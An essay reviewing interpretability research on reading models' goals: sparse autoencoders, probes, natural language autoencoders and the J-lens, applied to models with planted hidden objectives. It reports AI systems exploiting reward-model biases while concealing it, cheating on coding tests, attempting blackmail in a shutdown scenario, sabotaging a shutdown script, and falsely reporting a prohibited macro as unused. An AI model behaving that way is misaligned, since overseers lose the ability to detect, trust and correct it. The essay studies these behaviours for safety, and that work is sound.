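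Marks thought that when a simple baseline does as well as an autoencoder, the autoencoder's success on that task is less impressive than it seemed, and that interpretability beats other methods on fewer tasks than people believed, which makes the whole field less important. How much weight each conclusion deserves depends on the baseline. If linear probes can expose flaws in a dataset, as autoencoders can, the result mostly shifts credit from one interpretability technique to another. If the baseline involves no interpretability, as when semantic search did well in an auditing game, the result almost entirely supports the second conclusion. Marks thought a loss to an obvious baseline of this kind should almost always lower one's estimate of the field. He thought only defects such as poor reconstruction and blurry latents counted against autoencoders specifically.

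Marks also wrote that there had been no very strong reason to expect interpretability to help with this task in the first place. This weakens the argument, because failing at such a task is only weak evidence against the field. Suppose interpretability had a 20% chance of winning this comparison if it is broadly useful, and a 10% chance if it isn't. Starting from even odds, the loss lowers the probability that it is broadly useful only to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.9), or about 47%. A serious case against the whole field would need losses on tasks where understanding a model had a realistic chance of helping, and Marks complained that researchers had shown poor judgement in choosing such tasks.

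### How far the signatories went

Neel Nanda replied, as the announcement had, that his judgement did not rest on the probing result alone. He admitted that it was awkward to announce the judgement alongside research that was only one factor in it, though a more emotionally salient one. He also held that the large gap between sparse and dense probes still counted against sparse autoencoders, because the autoencoders had missed a useful concept.

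Marks's point about perfect autoencoders applies to the sparse probes, which could use only a few latents, but not to the probes that DeepMind trained on whole reconstructions, which also did worse on unfamiliar prompts. A perfect autoencoder would have reproduced each activation exactly, so a probe on its reconstructions would have done as well as one on the original activations. That part of the result is therefore about sparse autoencoders, and it is the best support for Nanda's narrower reading.

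Marks accepted much of Nanda's evidence but thought that some of it counted against interpretability as a whole. Arthur Conmy, who had also signed the announcement, agreed with most of this and wrote, "I personally have more broadly updated down on interp". He still thought that autoencoders delivered too little for the effort the field put into them, and he thought the same of cross-layer transcoders, a newer relative. He called the latest work on transcoders exciting but thought that many conditions would have to hold before it made a difference to safety.

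Another member of the team, the one who had compared autoencoders to clustering, took a position in between. They largely agreed with both of Marks's lessons and added that methods without access to a model's internals often explain its behaviour well enough today. But they thought this might not last, so interpretability was still worth pursuing as long as every new project tried strong baselines first.

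The signatories agreed to work less on autoencoders, but they did not agree on how far their reasons applied to the rest of interpretability. At least one of them had doubts about the wider field. Those doubts do not appear in the joint announcement, which calls interpreting the concepts in activations a crucial problem.

### When the data cannot separate two cues

Marks himself still saw value in interpretability, and expected most of it to come from "enabling oversight of cognition, despite not having data that isolates that cognition". In one of his examples, a model answering questions might give either the answer it judges correct or the answer it expects the human to judge correct. When the human is right, both mechanisms produce the same answer, so training on those questions can't favour the honest one.

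A small calculation shows why more data of the same kind doesn't help. Let a be the cue that the developer wants a classifier to use and b an unwanted one, each equal to +1 or −1, and let the classifier's score be

s = u·a + v·b

If a and b are equal in every training example, the score is always (u + v)·a, so the labels don't determine how to divide the weight between the two cues. A classifier with u = 1 and v = 3 gives the same training scores as one with u = 4 and v = 0. On an example with a = +1 and b = −1, the first scores −2 and the second +4, so they classify it differently. Training will produce some division, but it may depend on which cue is more prominent in the activations and not on which one the developer meant.

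Ordinary methods for removing an unwanted cue need at least some examples in which a and b differ. Marks proposes that a person could look inside the classifier, recognise b, and remove it without such examples. This use of interpretability differs from discovery, because the person may already know what b is.

### Removing gender from a classifier of professions

Marks and colleagues (2024) had tried this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* with a method called SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming). They used Bias in Bios, a dataset of short professional biographies labelled by profession and gender. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could get every example right from gender alone. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

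They trained a linear probe on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small open language model, averaged over all the words of a biography. They estimated which autoencoder latents contributed most to the probe's accuracy on the biased data, and kept 67. For each latent, a person then looked at the passages of general text where it was most active and the words it made the model more likely to produce. This person judged 55 of the latents irrelevant to profession, mostly because they related to gender, and set them to zero. As an optional last step, the researchers retrained the probe on the same biased data with those latents still set to zero.

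The table shows percentages on the balanced test set. For gender, 50% is ideal because it means the classifier's answers no longer reveal gender. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the biased data | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
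| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 latents removed, chosen with balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Trained on the balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

With retraining, SHIFT did about as well as a classifier trained on the balanced data. People were also remarkably good at judging which latents to choose. Using balanced data to choose them, which the method isn't supposed to do, gave the same accuracy on profession and lower accuracy for the worst group. The researchers also tried to apply SHIFT to single neurons, but gave up because they could interpret hardly any of them.

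The concept bottleneck represents each biography only by its similarity to 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and trains a probe on those similarities. When Marks wrote his replies, it was the only technique he knew of besides SHIFT that could work without data separating gender from profession. SHIFT also met his condition for a fair test, since a person had to read the latents.

### Deleting the gendered words

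A much simpler method also did well on the same task. The post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* describes removing pronouns and titles such as "she" and "Mr" from the biographies, then training a probe on what was left of the biased data. The probe reached 93.7% accuracy on profession and 89.2% for the worst group, without any autoencoder. Marks and colleagues had trained 19 autoencoders for their model, on about 2 billion tokens each.

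Deleting words did not quite match SHIFT under the same conditions. It scored 93.7% at layer 1 of the model but only 86.5% at layer 4, the layer used in the original experiment. Someone with only the biased data would have had no score showing that layer 1 was better. But this doesn't make SHIFT a practical success, since a list of words takes so much less work that most people would try it first.

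The post also tested which latents accounted for SHIFT's gain. Ten of the 55 came from an autoencoder on the model's embeddings, which represent each token before any layer has added context, so these latents can respond to little more than the tokens themselves. Removing only those 10 gave 85.6% on profession and 72.3% for the worst group, which was most of SHIFT's gain before retraining. Removing only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. SHIFT may therefore have worked here largely because it was an indirect way of deleting words. The 45 later latents still helped substantially on their own, which is weak evidence that SHIFT can do more than that, though some of them may have tracked the same words.

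The post concludes that Bias in Bios is too easy a task to validate SHIFT, not that SHIFT is a bad method. Marks responded similarly. He became less confident that SHIFT would work on harder tasks, but he thought the conceptual argument still held, because interpretability could solve a kind of problem that almost no other technique had a chance of solving. For example, when the unwanted cue is what a human evaluator believes, there is no list of words to delete.

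It's less clear that a person could recognise such a cue in an autoencoder. If one latent represents "true" and another represents "what people think is true", they will fire on much the same text and so probably get the same description. Gender and profession are easier to tell apart, since general text has plenty of female professors and male nurses. So the ambiguity that makes the labels useless for training could also make the latents hard to interpret.

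Later work used harder data but did not quite test Marks's idea. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced the human reader with a language model and added a larger model and a set of Amazon reviews. They scored each autoencoder by

S = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

where A_base is the biased classifier's accuracy, A_abl its accuracy after the removal of latents, and A_oracle the accuracy of a classifier trained on the intended concept. The original SHIFT result without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86. Karvonen and colleagues wanted to compare autoencoders with one another, and did not aim to beat other ways of removing a concept.

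They also introduced a faster version without a reader, which trains a probe to predict the unwanted cue and removes the latents that influence that probe most. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for autoencoders, uses this selection rule. The rule is a sensible way to measure whether an autoencoder keeps gender and profession in separate latents, but it needs labelled data that distinguish the two, which Marks assumed a developer wouldn't have. So a high score on this test doesn't show that interpretability methods can work without such data.

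### Could developers simply build the data?

One participant in the discussion asked Marks whether the problem he had raised would arise in practice. The participant didn't really expect it to if developers put significant effort into creating the missing data, since interpretability would take significant effort too.

The objection is plainly right for Bias in Bios. Anyone who suspects that a classifier relies on gender can collect biographies of female professors, and training on balanced data worked as well as any method in the table. The objection also applies to many less trivial cases. For example, a developer could separate the truth from what an evaluator believes by using questions that experts can answer but the evaluator gets wrong.

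The objection is weaker where nobody knows the right answers, because the developer must hope that what the model learned from checkable questions carries over. It also assumes that constructed examples bring out the behaviour, but a model that recognises them as tests may behave differently in use. These cases may well be the important ones for safety, but nobody has yet shown that SHIFT works on any of them. The researcher who ran the word-deletion experiment knew of no research that tried to separate concepts such as sycophancy and correctness in a reward model, the model that grades answers during training. A useful trial would try to separate such concepts with SHIFT and by building new data, give both methods equal budgets, and score them on cases that neither had used.

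### Three claims about reading a model

The exchange conflates three claims: that a model's activations contain some piece of information, that people can understand how the model represents it, and that understanding the representation works better than other methods for some purpose. DeepMind's probing result has different implications for each.

The probing result weakens the claim that understanding works better, but only for a task with thousands of labelled examples. Even then the evidence is indirect, because nobody used an understanding of the latents to build the probes. The experiment restricted the probes to a few latents as a substitute. Word deletion provides more direct evidence against the claim, because this simple method matched SHIFT, which did rely on people's understanding.

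The probing result has little bearing on whether people can understand a model's representations. It gives some reason to doubt that autoencoders represent harmful intent in a few readable latents, but the dense probe's direction may or may not have an intelligible explanation, and the team didn't need one. For simpler concepts, the evidence is more encouraging. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, human raters scored the latents most relevant to the biographies at 81.5 out of 100 for interpretability, compared with 36.0 for neurons. The raters were machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety, so other people might have found the latents harder to interpret.

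The results give stronger support to the claim that activations contain the information. Smith and colleagues took the dense probe's near-perfect score as a sign that the model contains information about harmful intent, and a probe can extract it with a single weighted sum, even if part of what it extracts is wording. Conmy's change of direction is compatible with this. He wrote that he had done little mechanistic interpretability since the project's first experiments and had worked on "model internals and evals" instead. A researcher can thus lose faith in understanding models and still find their activations useful. But the information that DeepMind's probe found was about the user's intent, which the model could infer from the prompt. A goal that the model acquired in training need not appear in any prompt, and a probe for it would need labelled examples of models or situations in which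 that goal is active.

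## Whether a model's own goals can be read from its internals

People can label harmful intent in a user's prompt by reading the prompt, but a goal that a model learned in training may show only in a pattern across many actions. Nobody has correct labels for such goals to train a probe on.

A more basic problem with probing is that it needs examples both with and without the goal. If a model has the same goal all the time, all its activations belong to one class, and a classifier that always outputs "yes" gets a perfect score without learning anything. Researchers can take examples without the goal from a second model, but two models usually differ in other ways as well, and the probe may detect one of those differences instead. They can also compare situations in which the goal would change the model's behaviour with situations in which it wouldn't, but they have to guess the goal first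 to choose the situations. DeepMind's result on harmful prompts is therefore only weak evidence about whether probes can detect goals.

### What a readable goal requires

Suppose a model adds chocolate to every recipe. It may represent a goal, such as scoring well with the system that graded it in training, and add chocolate because it has learned that the grader rewards chocolate. Or training may have given it separate habits for recipes and for other subjects, with nothing inside it that represents a common purpose. The recipes would be the same in both cases, but researchers could read a goal from the model's internals only in the first.

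Even if the model represents its goal, an investigator who doesn't know what to look for still needs a method to find that representation among thousands of others.

To show that a representation works as a goal, researchers have to change it and check that the model's behaviour changes in the way expected of that goal. Correctly identifying what it represents isn't enough, because a model that has read about arson will have some representation of arson whether or not arson is its goal. If a model adds chocolate to recipes to please its grader, removing that aim should stop it adding chocolate and stop its other attempts to please the grader, while leaving it able to explain what a grader is. A latent for chocolate would fail this test, since removing it would change only the recipes.

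### The hidden-objective auditing game

Anthropic built a model with a hidden goal for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 experiment by Sam Marks and colleagues. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the model got this goal. Researchers trained a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 on text that included made-up documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper. According to these documents, the paper showed that all reward models, which score a model's responses during training, share 52 biases. Some were harmless, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and some were harmful, such as giving lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

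The model also exploited the other five biases, which the researchers had left out of that later training. This suggests that it had learned something more general than 47 separate behaviors.

Four teams who knew nothing about the goal then tried to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, using sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The fourth team could only prompt the model and did not find it.

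The autoencoders were useful in this game. An investigator could see which latents fired while the model behaved oddly, look up the training passages on which those latents fired most strongly, and find the documents about reward-model biases. DeepMind's team objected that a simpler search might have found the suspicious documents, since they were in the training data. Semantic search, which looks for passages close in meaning to a query, did work well. In later experiments by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, AI agents that could search only the text from the first stage of training often searched for "reward model" or something similar and found the Oxford documents almost at once.

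A follow-up by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic strengthens the objection. AI agents given the same task succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training text did not include the Oxford documents. The autoencoder may therefore have mostly helped the agents find incriminating text. That might still be useful to a developer who has the data, but there may be no document that describes a goal produced by a badly designed reward.

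Even so, in December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team listed the extraction of a hidden goal among the successes of sparse autoencoders. It also recommended testing new methods with this kind of blind search, because it measures whether researchers can understand what is going on inside a model. The recommendation suggests that the team did not think goals were unreadable in principle.

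### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether an auditor could find the same motive without access to the documents. Their method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), describes an activation in ordinary sentences instead of a list of latents. It consists of two language models. The verbalizer, AV, receives an activation h and writes a description z of no more than about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, AR, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training makes the average error as small as possible:

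L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖², where AV writes z from h

Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions from which the reconstructor can rebuild h accurately. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

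Both parts start as copies of the model under study. Without preparation, these copies wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained them on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked Claude to imagine what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a passage.

For the audit, the researchers trained an NLA and a sparse autoencoder on general text that did not contain the Oxford documents. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then questioned the model, inspected its activations and wrote a report. To succeed, the report had to establish that the model knew about reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon, not just list odd habits. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an NLA but no training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of audits. Agents without an NLA succeeded in less than 3%, even if they had other interpretability tools.

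The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. It had latents for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias that connects them. The NLA hardly increased the number of habits that agents found, but it helped them see what the habits had in common. It also helped agents that could search all the training data. It did not help agents that could search only the first-stage text, because the Oxford documents were so easy to find there.

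A success rate of 12% is low for one audit, but it adds up. If ten audits were independent, the chance that at least one of them found the motive would be

1 − 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 0.72

compared with 0.26 for ten audits that each had a 3% chance. An investigator would then have ten reports, most of them wrong, and would have to pick out the right one without knowing the answer.

It's less clear that the agents read the motive from the activations. The verbalizer began as a copy of the audited model, so its weights had learned about the fictional Oxford study. When it described an activation as a case of "known reward model biases", the activation may have contained that idea, or it may have contained only something about chocolate in an omelette, with the verbalizer supplying the rest from memory. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the NLA's starting weights had implicit knowledge of the documents,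 and they interpret the result as NLA training drawing out that knowledge. They also warn that a verbalizer could in principle infer things that an activation doesn't encode.

An auditor may not care which of these happened, since the NLA revealed the motive either way, and developers could start one from any model they wanted to audit. But the comparison with the sparse autoencoder was uneven, because the autoencoder started with no knowledge of the documents. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by feeding activations from an ordinary model reading the same chocolate recipes to the same verbalizer. If the verbalizer still mentioned reward-model biases, the idea must be coming from the verbalizer itself.

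The result also depended on the layer. Explanations from NLAs trained just before the middle of the model mentioned reward-model biases and sometimes named the Oxford study. Those from NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through often mentioned individual biases but not the idea behind them. The researchers could choose the layer because earlier work on this model had already located the concept. An auditor looking for an unknown goal would have to search many layers, each requiring a separate NLA that takes a lot of compute to train.

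### Words that a model is ready to use

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tried a cheaper method on the same planted goal. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to use, either now or later. For each layer ℓ they compute how a small change in an activation there affects the activations in the last layer, and average this effect over token positions and a thousand texts:

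J_ℓ = E [∂h_(final,t′) / ∂h_(ℓ,t)], with t′ ≥ t

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here t is the position of the change, and t′ is the same position or a later one. The model uses the matrix W_U to turn its last activation into scores for words, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The average matters because a single text would mix the model's general tendency to produce a word with whatever it was doing in that text.

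The name "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that a thought becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues found that the concepts their lens picks out play a somewhat similar role. When a prompt asks how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appears in the lens before the answer, and replacing it with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Some of the model's intermediate steps are therefore concepts that a person can read and alter. A goal that the model uses in its reasoning might be readable in the same way.

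In the model with the planted goal, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words at the start of its answers, even when someone asked it to multiply 17 by 23. In a comparison model without the goal, neither word appeared on any prompt. An older lens, which skips the matrix J_ℓ, showed neither word in the model with the goal.

This is good evidence that training had left a readable trace. But the researchers already knew the goal when they counted two words as fitting it. Someone who didn't know it would have seen a list of mostly ordinary words, such as "assistant", "chat" and "prompt", and would have had to guess that "reward" and "bias" were the ones that mattered.

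The same study includes a second model organism, which had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of its answers. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes this as a malicious goal that was visible even when the model wasn't acting on it.

Gurnee and colleagues compared four stages of the model's training. The suspicious words were already common after the model had been trained on made-up documents about cheating, before any reinforcement learning had rewarded it for cheating. At that stage, the words might reflect the content of those documents rather than a goal of the model's own. But the signal grew when the model learned to cheat and shrank somewhat after safety training, as expected if it tracked a disposition. Testing a model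 that had been trained on the documents but demonstrably never cheated would help to settle this, and the same control would be useful for the Oxford documents.

A word from the lens can also look more incriminating than it is. In one of Anthropic's tests, a tool returned a wrong number to Claude Opus 4.6, which gave the user the right number without mentioning the difference. The lens had shown "hiding" before the wrong number arrived. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the word to the instructions, which had presented the tool calls as private.

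### Probes for deception

Detecting deception is closer to detecting a goal than detecting harmful prompts is, because deception is something the model itself does. In 2025 Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained linear probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, using simple, labelled examples of honesty and dishonesty. It then tested the probes on more realistic cases in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a test. The probes separated honest from deceptive answers with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. Probes that used a sparse autoencoder's latents did less well, which extends DeepMind's result from harmful requests to deception by the model.

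Apollo's probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat answers. That false-alarm rate may be too high. If 100 of a million answers were deceptive, the probe would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 10,000 honest answers, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. Apollo judged the probe's performance insufficient for a robust defence.

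A probe of this kind can detect that a model is lying but not why. A model may lie because it was instructed to play a role, because it has learned to spare people's feelings, or because it has a goal of avoiding retraining. Only the last would involve the sort of hidden goal that worries safety researchers, and the labels do not distinguish it from the others.

Different kinds of deception may also look different inside a model. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes a way to examine this, borrowed from earlier work. Researchers train a linear classifier to detect deception, remove the direction it uses from every activation, train another classifier on what remains, and repeat. If later classifiers still work, the information lies along several directions, and a single linear probe uses only some of it.

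*Telling FIBS* (2026) reviews how probes compare with monitors that read only a model's text, and the results are mixed. Probes did as well or better at several tasks, including detecting models that answer dangerous questions with deliberate falsehoods. But methods that use internals did not improve an AI auditing agent's results in an experiment by Sheshadri and colleagues (2026), and probes were ineffective in another experiment, on models with a hidden goal. So access to internals doesn't automatically give an auditor an advantage, although a poor result may partly reflect how well an agent uses its tools.

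### Changing what a model believes about its situation

Researchers often infer a person's goal by changing what the person believes. If someone stops taking a road after hearing that the shop at the end has closed, they were probably going to the shop. Similar experiments work on a language model and don't require finding the goal in the model's internals.

In the best-known example, Anthropic's researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reduce its awareness of being tested, and its measured misalignment rose from 0% to about 8%. Autoencoders did not beat a simple steering vector there, which counts against them. The vector's success still supports working with internals, because the researchers used an internal representation to expose behaviour that ordinary testing had missed.

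The vector represented a belief about the situation, so the experiment showed that the model's good behaviour partly depended on that belief. It did not show what goal the model was pursuing when it misbehaved. Google DeepMind's team also notes that it is hard to verify that such a change in behaviour comes from reduced awareness and not from a side effect of the intervention.

Gurnee and colleagues ran a related experiment with their lens. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a scenario in which it works as an email assistant and learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. They then removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario" from the model's activations. With these directions removed, the model said it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0. In most runs it still refused on ethical grounds.

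Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the study. Neel Nanda, in his part of the *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), called this result confounded because removing those directions might simply stop the model from writing words such as "test", and what it writes affects what it does next. He still expected a real effect in the same direction, because the unaltered model had never attempted blackmail, even in the runs where it didn't mention a test.

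A rough calculation supports him. About 29% of the 180 unaltered runs, or 52, did not mention a test. Suppose that not mentioning it were all that mattered, so that each of these runs had the same chance of blackmail as an altered run, 13/180 or about 7%. The chance of seeing no blackmail in 52 runs would then be

(1 − 13/180)⁵² ≈ 0.02

This assumes that the runs were independent and that the silent ones were otherwise typical. Neither assumption is certain, so the confound remains possible, but it seems unlikely to explain everything.

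NLAs allow a more precise version of the same kind of experiment, because a researcher can edit the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number but hinted in its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of an activation, turned both versions back into activations, and used the difference for steering:

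Δ = AR(z_edited) − AR(z_original)

h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The model gave odd numbers more often than when it was steered with a random vector. If changing its belief about what earns a reward changes its answer, something in the model was directing it towards the reward. Of the experiments discussed here, this one comes closest to reading a model's goal and showing that the goal affects its behaviour. However, small changes to the prompt altered the behaviour considerably, and the effect did not seem to reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

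NLAs can also detect signs that a model suspects a test but doesn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined 50 random tokens in each of Opus 4.6's answers and counted an answer if the description of any of them mentioned an evaluation. More than 5% of answers counted in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never voiced any suspicion. Anthropic reports a rate of 16% in a test of destructive actions in coding, compared with less than 1% in real conversations. Nobody can check these figures against what the model believed, but they rose and fell as expected when the researchers steered the model or made the tests more realistic. The measure also missed a lot, and in the blackmail test it found less suspicion than the model openly stated, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long answer.

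### A goal that turned out to be an ambiguous instruction

A model's behaviour can suggest a goal the model doesn't have. In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown script so they could keep working through a list of tasks. This looked like self-preservation.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda of DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown. They read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, and found that it was trying to finish the tasks, which it treated as its main instruction. When they added a sentence to the prompt saying that the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared in Gemini and in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

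The study needed no activations, autoencoders or probes. Changing the prompt was enough to test the two explanations, because a clearer instruction should have ended the resistance if the model had misunderstood its priorities, but not if it was determined to survive. The result doesn't rule out a weak preference for survival that a clear instruction overrides, but the behaviour can be explained without one.

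Several of Google DeepMind's later recommendations follow this example. The team advises researchers to start with prompting, steering, probing and reading the chain of thought, and to design new methods only if these fail. It treats being able to predictably stop a behaviour with a small prompt change as a test of whether researchers understand it.

Reading the chain of thought reveals a model's motive only if the model writes that motive down. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the instructions for a coding task prohibited macros. The model used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had used none. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that its written reasoning never mentioned this, but that NLA descriptions referred to misleading a grader. Without access to the model's internals, one would have to infer the motive from the false line alone. Most people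 would have guessed it in this case, but a subtler deception might leave no such clue in the text.

### Planted goals and natural ones

The most encouraging results come from goals that researchers planted, which may be easier to find than goals a model develops on its own. The Oxford documents named and explained the planted goal, and the words the model read in them, such as "reward models" and "biases", were the ones that appeared in the lens. A goal learned from many small rewards may not correspond to any English phrase. Because a J-lens works word by word, it could miss such a goal or show it only as loosely related terms. A sparse autoencoder doesn't depend on words, but the audits showed that it may not have a latent for the goal either.

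Planted goals can be harder to uncover in one respect. Researchers had trained the Haiku model to conceal what it was doing, whereas a model with an accidental goal might reveal it when asked. But the prepared vocabulary, which makes planted goals easier to find, seems to me the larger effect.

### Invented explanations

Training rewards an NLA for descriptions that help rebuild an activation, and a false description can do that nearly as well as a true one. If a text is about a Korean dynasty, a description that names the wrong king of that dynasty still gives the reconstructor most of the information it needs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed about the same throughout training. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely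 to be true.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measures the problem directly by scoring a true account of an activation against rival accounts, using the autoencoder's explanations as evidence. The true account won all 320 comparisons when the rivals described other activations. But it won only 56% to 64% of comparisons when the rivals were fluent accounts of the same activation with one, two or four false claims. Guessing would give 50%.

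This weakness matters a great deal for goals. "The model knows that graders like chocolate" and "the model wants to please its grader" share a theme but differ in a single claim. An auditor needs to know which is true, and can't find out by following the advice to trust themes over details.

More training won't necessarily make the explanations more accurate. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) attributes the gap between good reconstruction and true explanation to the training objective, whatever the model's size. It proposes training the model under study so that simple linear readouts can recover chosen facts from its activations. Developers would have to choose those facts in advance, which is difficult for a goal that nobody suspects. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested NLAs on tasks such as catching a silent fabrication.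 Results on all their evaluations improved early in training, but longer training made some of the auditing results worse. They reduced the number of false claims by changing the method, for example by using activations from several layers and tokens, so the present error rate is not a fixed limit.

Nanda expects many false positives from the J-lens too. He reproduced the study's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He considers the lens about as useful as sparse autoencoders, in that both are good for suggesting hypotheses but less good for confirming them.

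### When a search finds nothing

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and that an audit finds such a goal 12% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the probability of a hidden goal becomes

(0.10 × 0.88) / (0.10 × 0.88 + 0.90) ≈ 0.089

If a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden goal, and an audit that detects 10% of such goals finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 9%. With an audit that detects 90% of them, it would fall to about 1%. Developers who want to rely on a clean result therefore need to know the detection rate for the kind of goal they fear, and so far researchers have measured that rate only for goals they planted themselves.

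A method might also miss a goal for specific reasons. The J-lens describes a part of the activations that never accounted for more than a tenth of their variance. Gurnee and colleagues found that well-practised skills, such as continuing a passage in Spanish, bypass that part, and they warn that a thoroughly practised bad behaviour might do the same. An NLA could miss information that a model can't put into words, such as the trigger of a backdoor (a planted behaviour that only a particular input sets off). A linear probe might detect that trigger, but somebody would first have to suspect it and label examples.

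### A test that could settle more of the question

The existing audits mostly involve one model, which was trained on documents describing its goal. A stronger test would use many models of several kinds. Some would acquire a goal from a flawed reward, without any text describing it. Others would read documents about such a goal without being rewarded for pursuing it. A third group would learn the same visible habits one at a time, with no common purpose, and a fourth would have no planted flaw.

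Two groups of investigators would have equal budgets and wouldn't know which model was which. One group could use prompts, answers and chains of thought, and the other could also use activations. Each investigator would say whether a model had a goal, name it, and predict what the model would do in situations the organisers had withheld. The second group would also have to alter the supposed goal and show that the predicted behaviours changed together. Investigators would lose points for false alarms, so they couldn't win by reporting a goal in every model.

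If the group with activations correctly named goals that the other group missed, and didn't attribute those goals to models that had only read about them, that would show that goals can be read from the internals of at least this kind of model. If autoencoders failed while other internal methods succeeded, the problem would be with autoencoders. If no internal method did better than prompts and chains of thought, that would be much stronger evidence against using interpretability to find goals than anything in DeepMind's experiment. A failure by both groups would be harder to interpret, because the flawed rewards might have produced only a collection of habits rather than a goal. The organisers could reduce that risk by first checking, however much computing that took, that each model's behaviour in the reserved situations followed from a single aim.

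## Whether DeepMind gave up on fully understanding models

When Google DeepMind's interpretability team scaled back its work on sparse autoencoders in March 2025, it still called interpreting the concepts in a model's activations a crucial problem. By December it had dropped a much larger aim, near-complete reverse-engineering, which would mean explaining almost everything a network computes. Between the two announcements, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, published doubts that he said were not his employer's.

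### Nanda's doubts about reliability

In May 2025 Nanda criticized an argument he had once believed. According to this argument, interpretability is the realistic way to make sure that a powerful system is safe, because a deceptive AI can tell its testers whatever they want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal processing. Nanda replied that people who argue this way judge the flaws of external tests more harshly than equally deep flaws in interpretability.

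The tools miss things, and researchers have no correct account of a model to check their explanations against. Networks also seem to combine some clean structure with a long tail of special cases and half-learned habits. Nanda guessed that deception would be in the clean part but couldn't be sure. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computation so that the tools can't read it. He worried most about proving that a model isn't deceptive. Researchers may find evidence of deception, but if they find none, they can't easily tell whether they looked in the right place, or whether they would need to understand 90% of the model or 99.99% to rule it out.

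He used "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He didn't expect external methods to reach that level either. These include reading the model's chain of thought, asking many copies the same question and looking for inconsistencies, and giving a model fake opportunities to misbehave. But he still wanted both interpretability and external methods, because a weak check is worth adding if it fails for different reasons from the others.

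Suppose each check misses 20% of dangerous actions. If the misses are independent, three checks together miss 0.2³, or 0.8%, and five catch more than 99.9%. But if one dangerous action in twenty gets past every check, perhaps because the model has learned how they all work, developers will miss at least 5% however many checks they add. Internal and external methods presumably share fewer blind spots than two external ones do, which is the main reason to combine them, but a model able to evade both could still get that 5% past every check.

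Nanda's argument is about what human researchers can achieve without a major change in methods. He did not feel able to predict what large numbers of AI researchers might do. One reader agreed with most of the argument but thought Nanda relied too much on chains of thought, since future models may reason in a form that people can't read. Such reasoning would weaken the external methods in the portfolio and make even unreliable internal methods more valuable.

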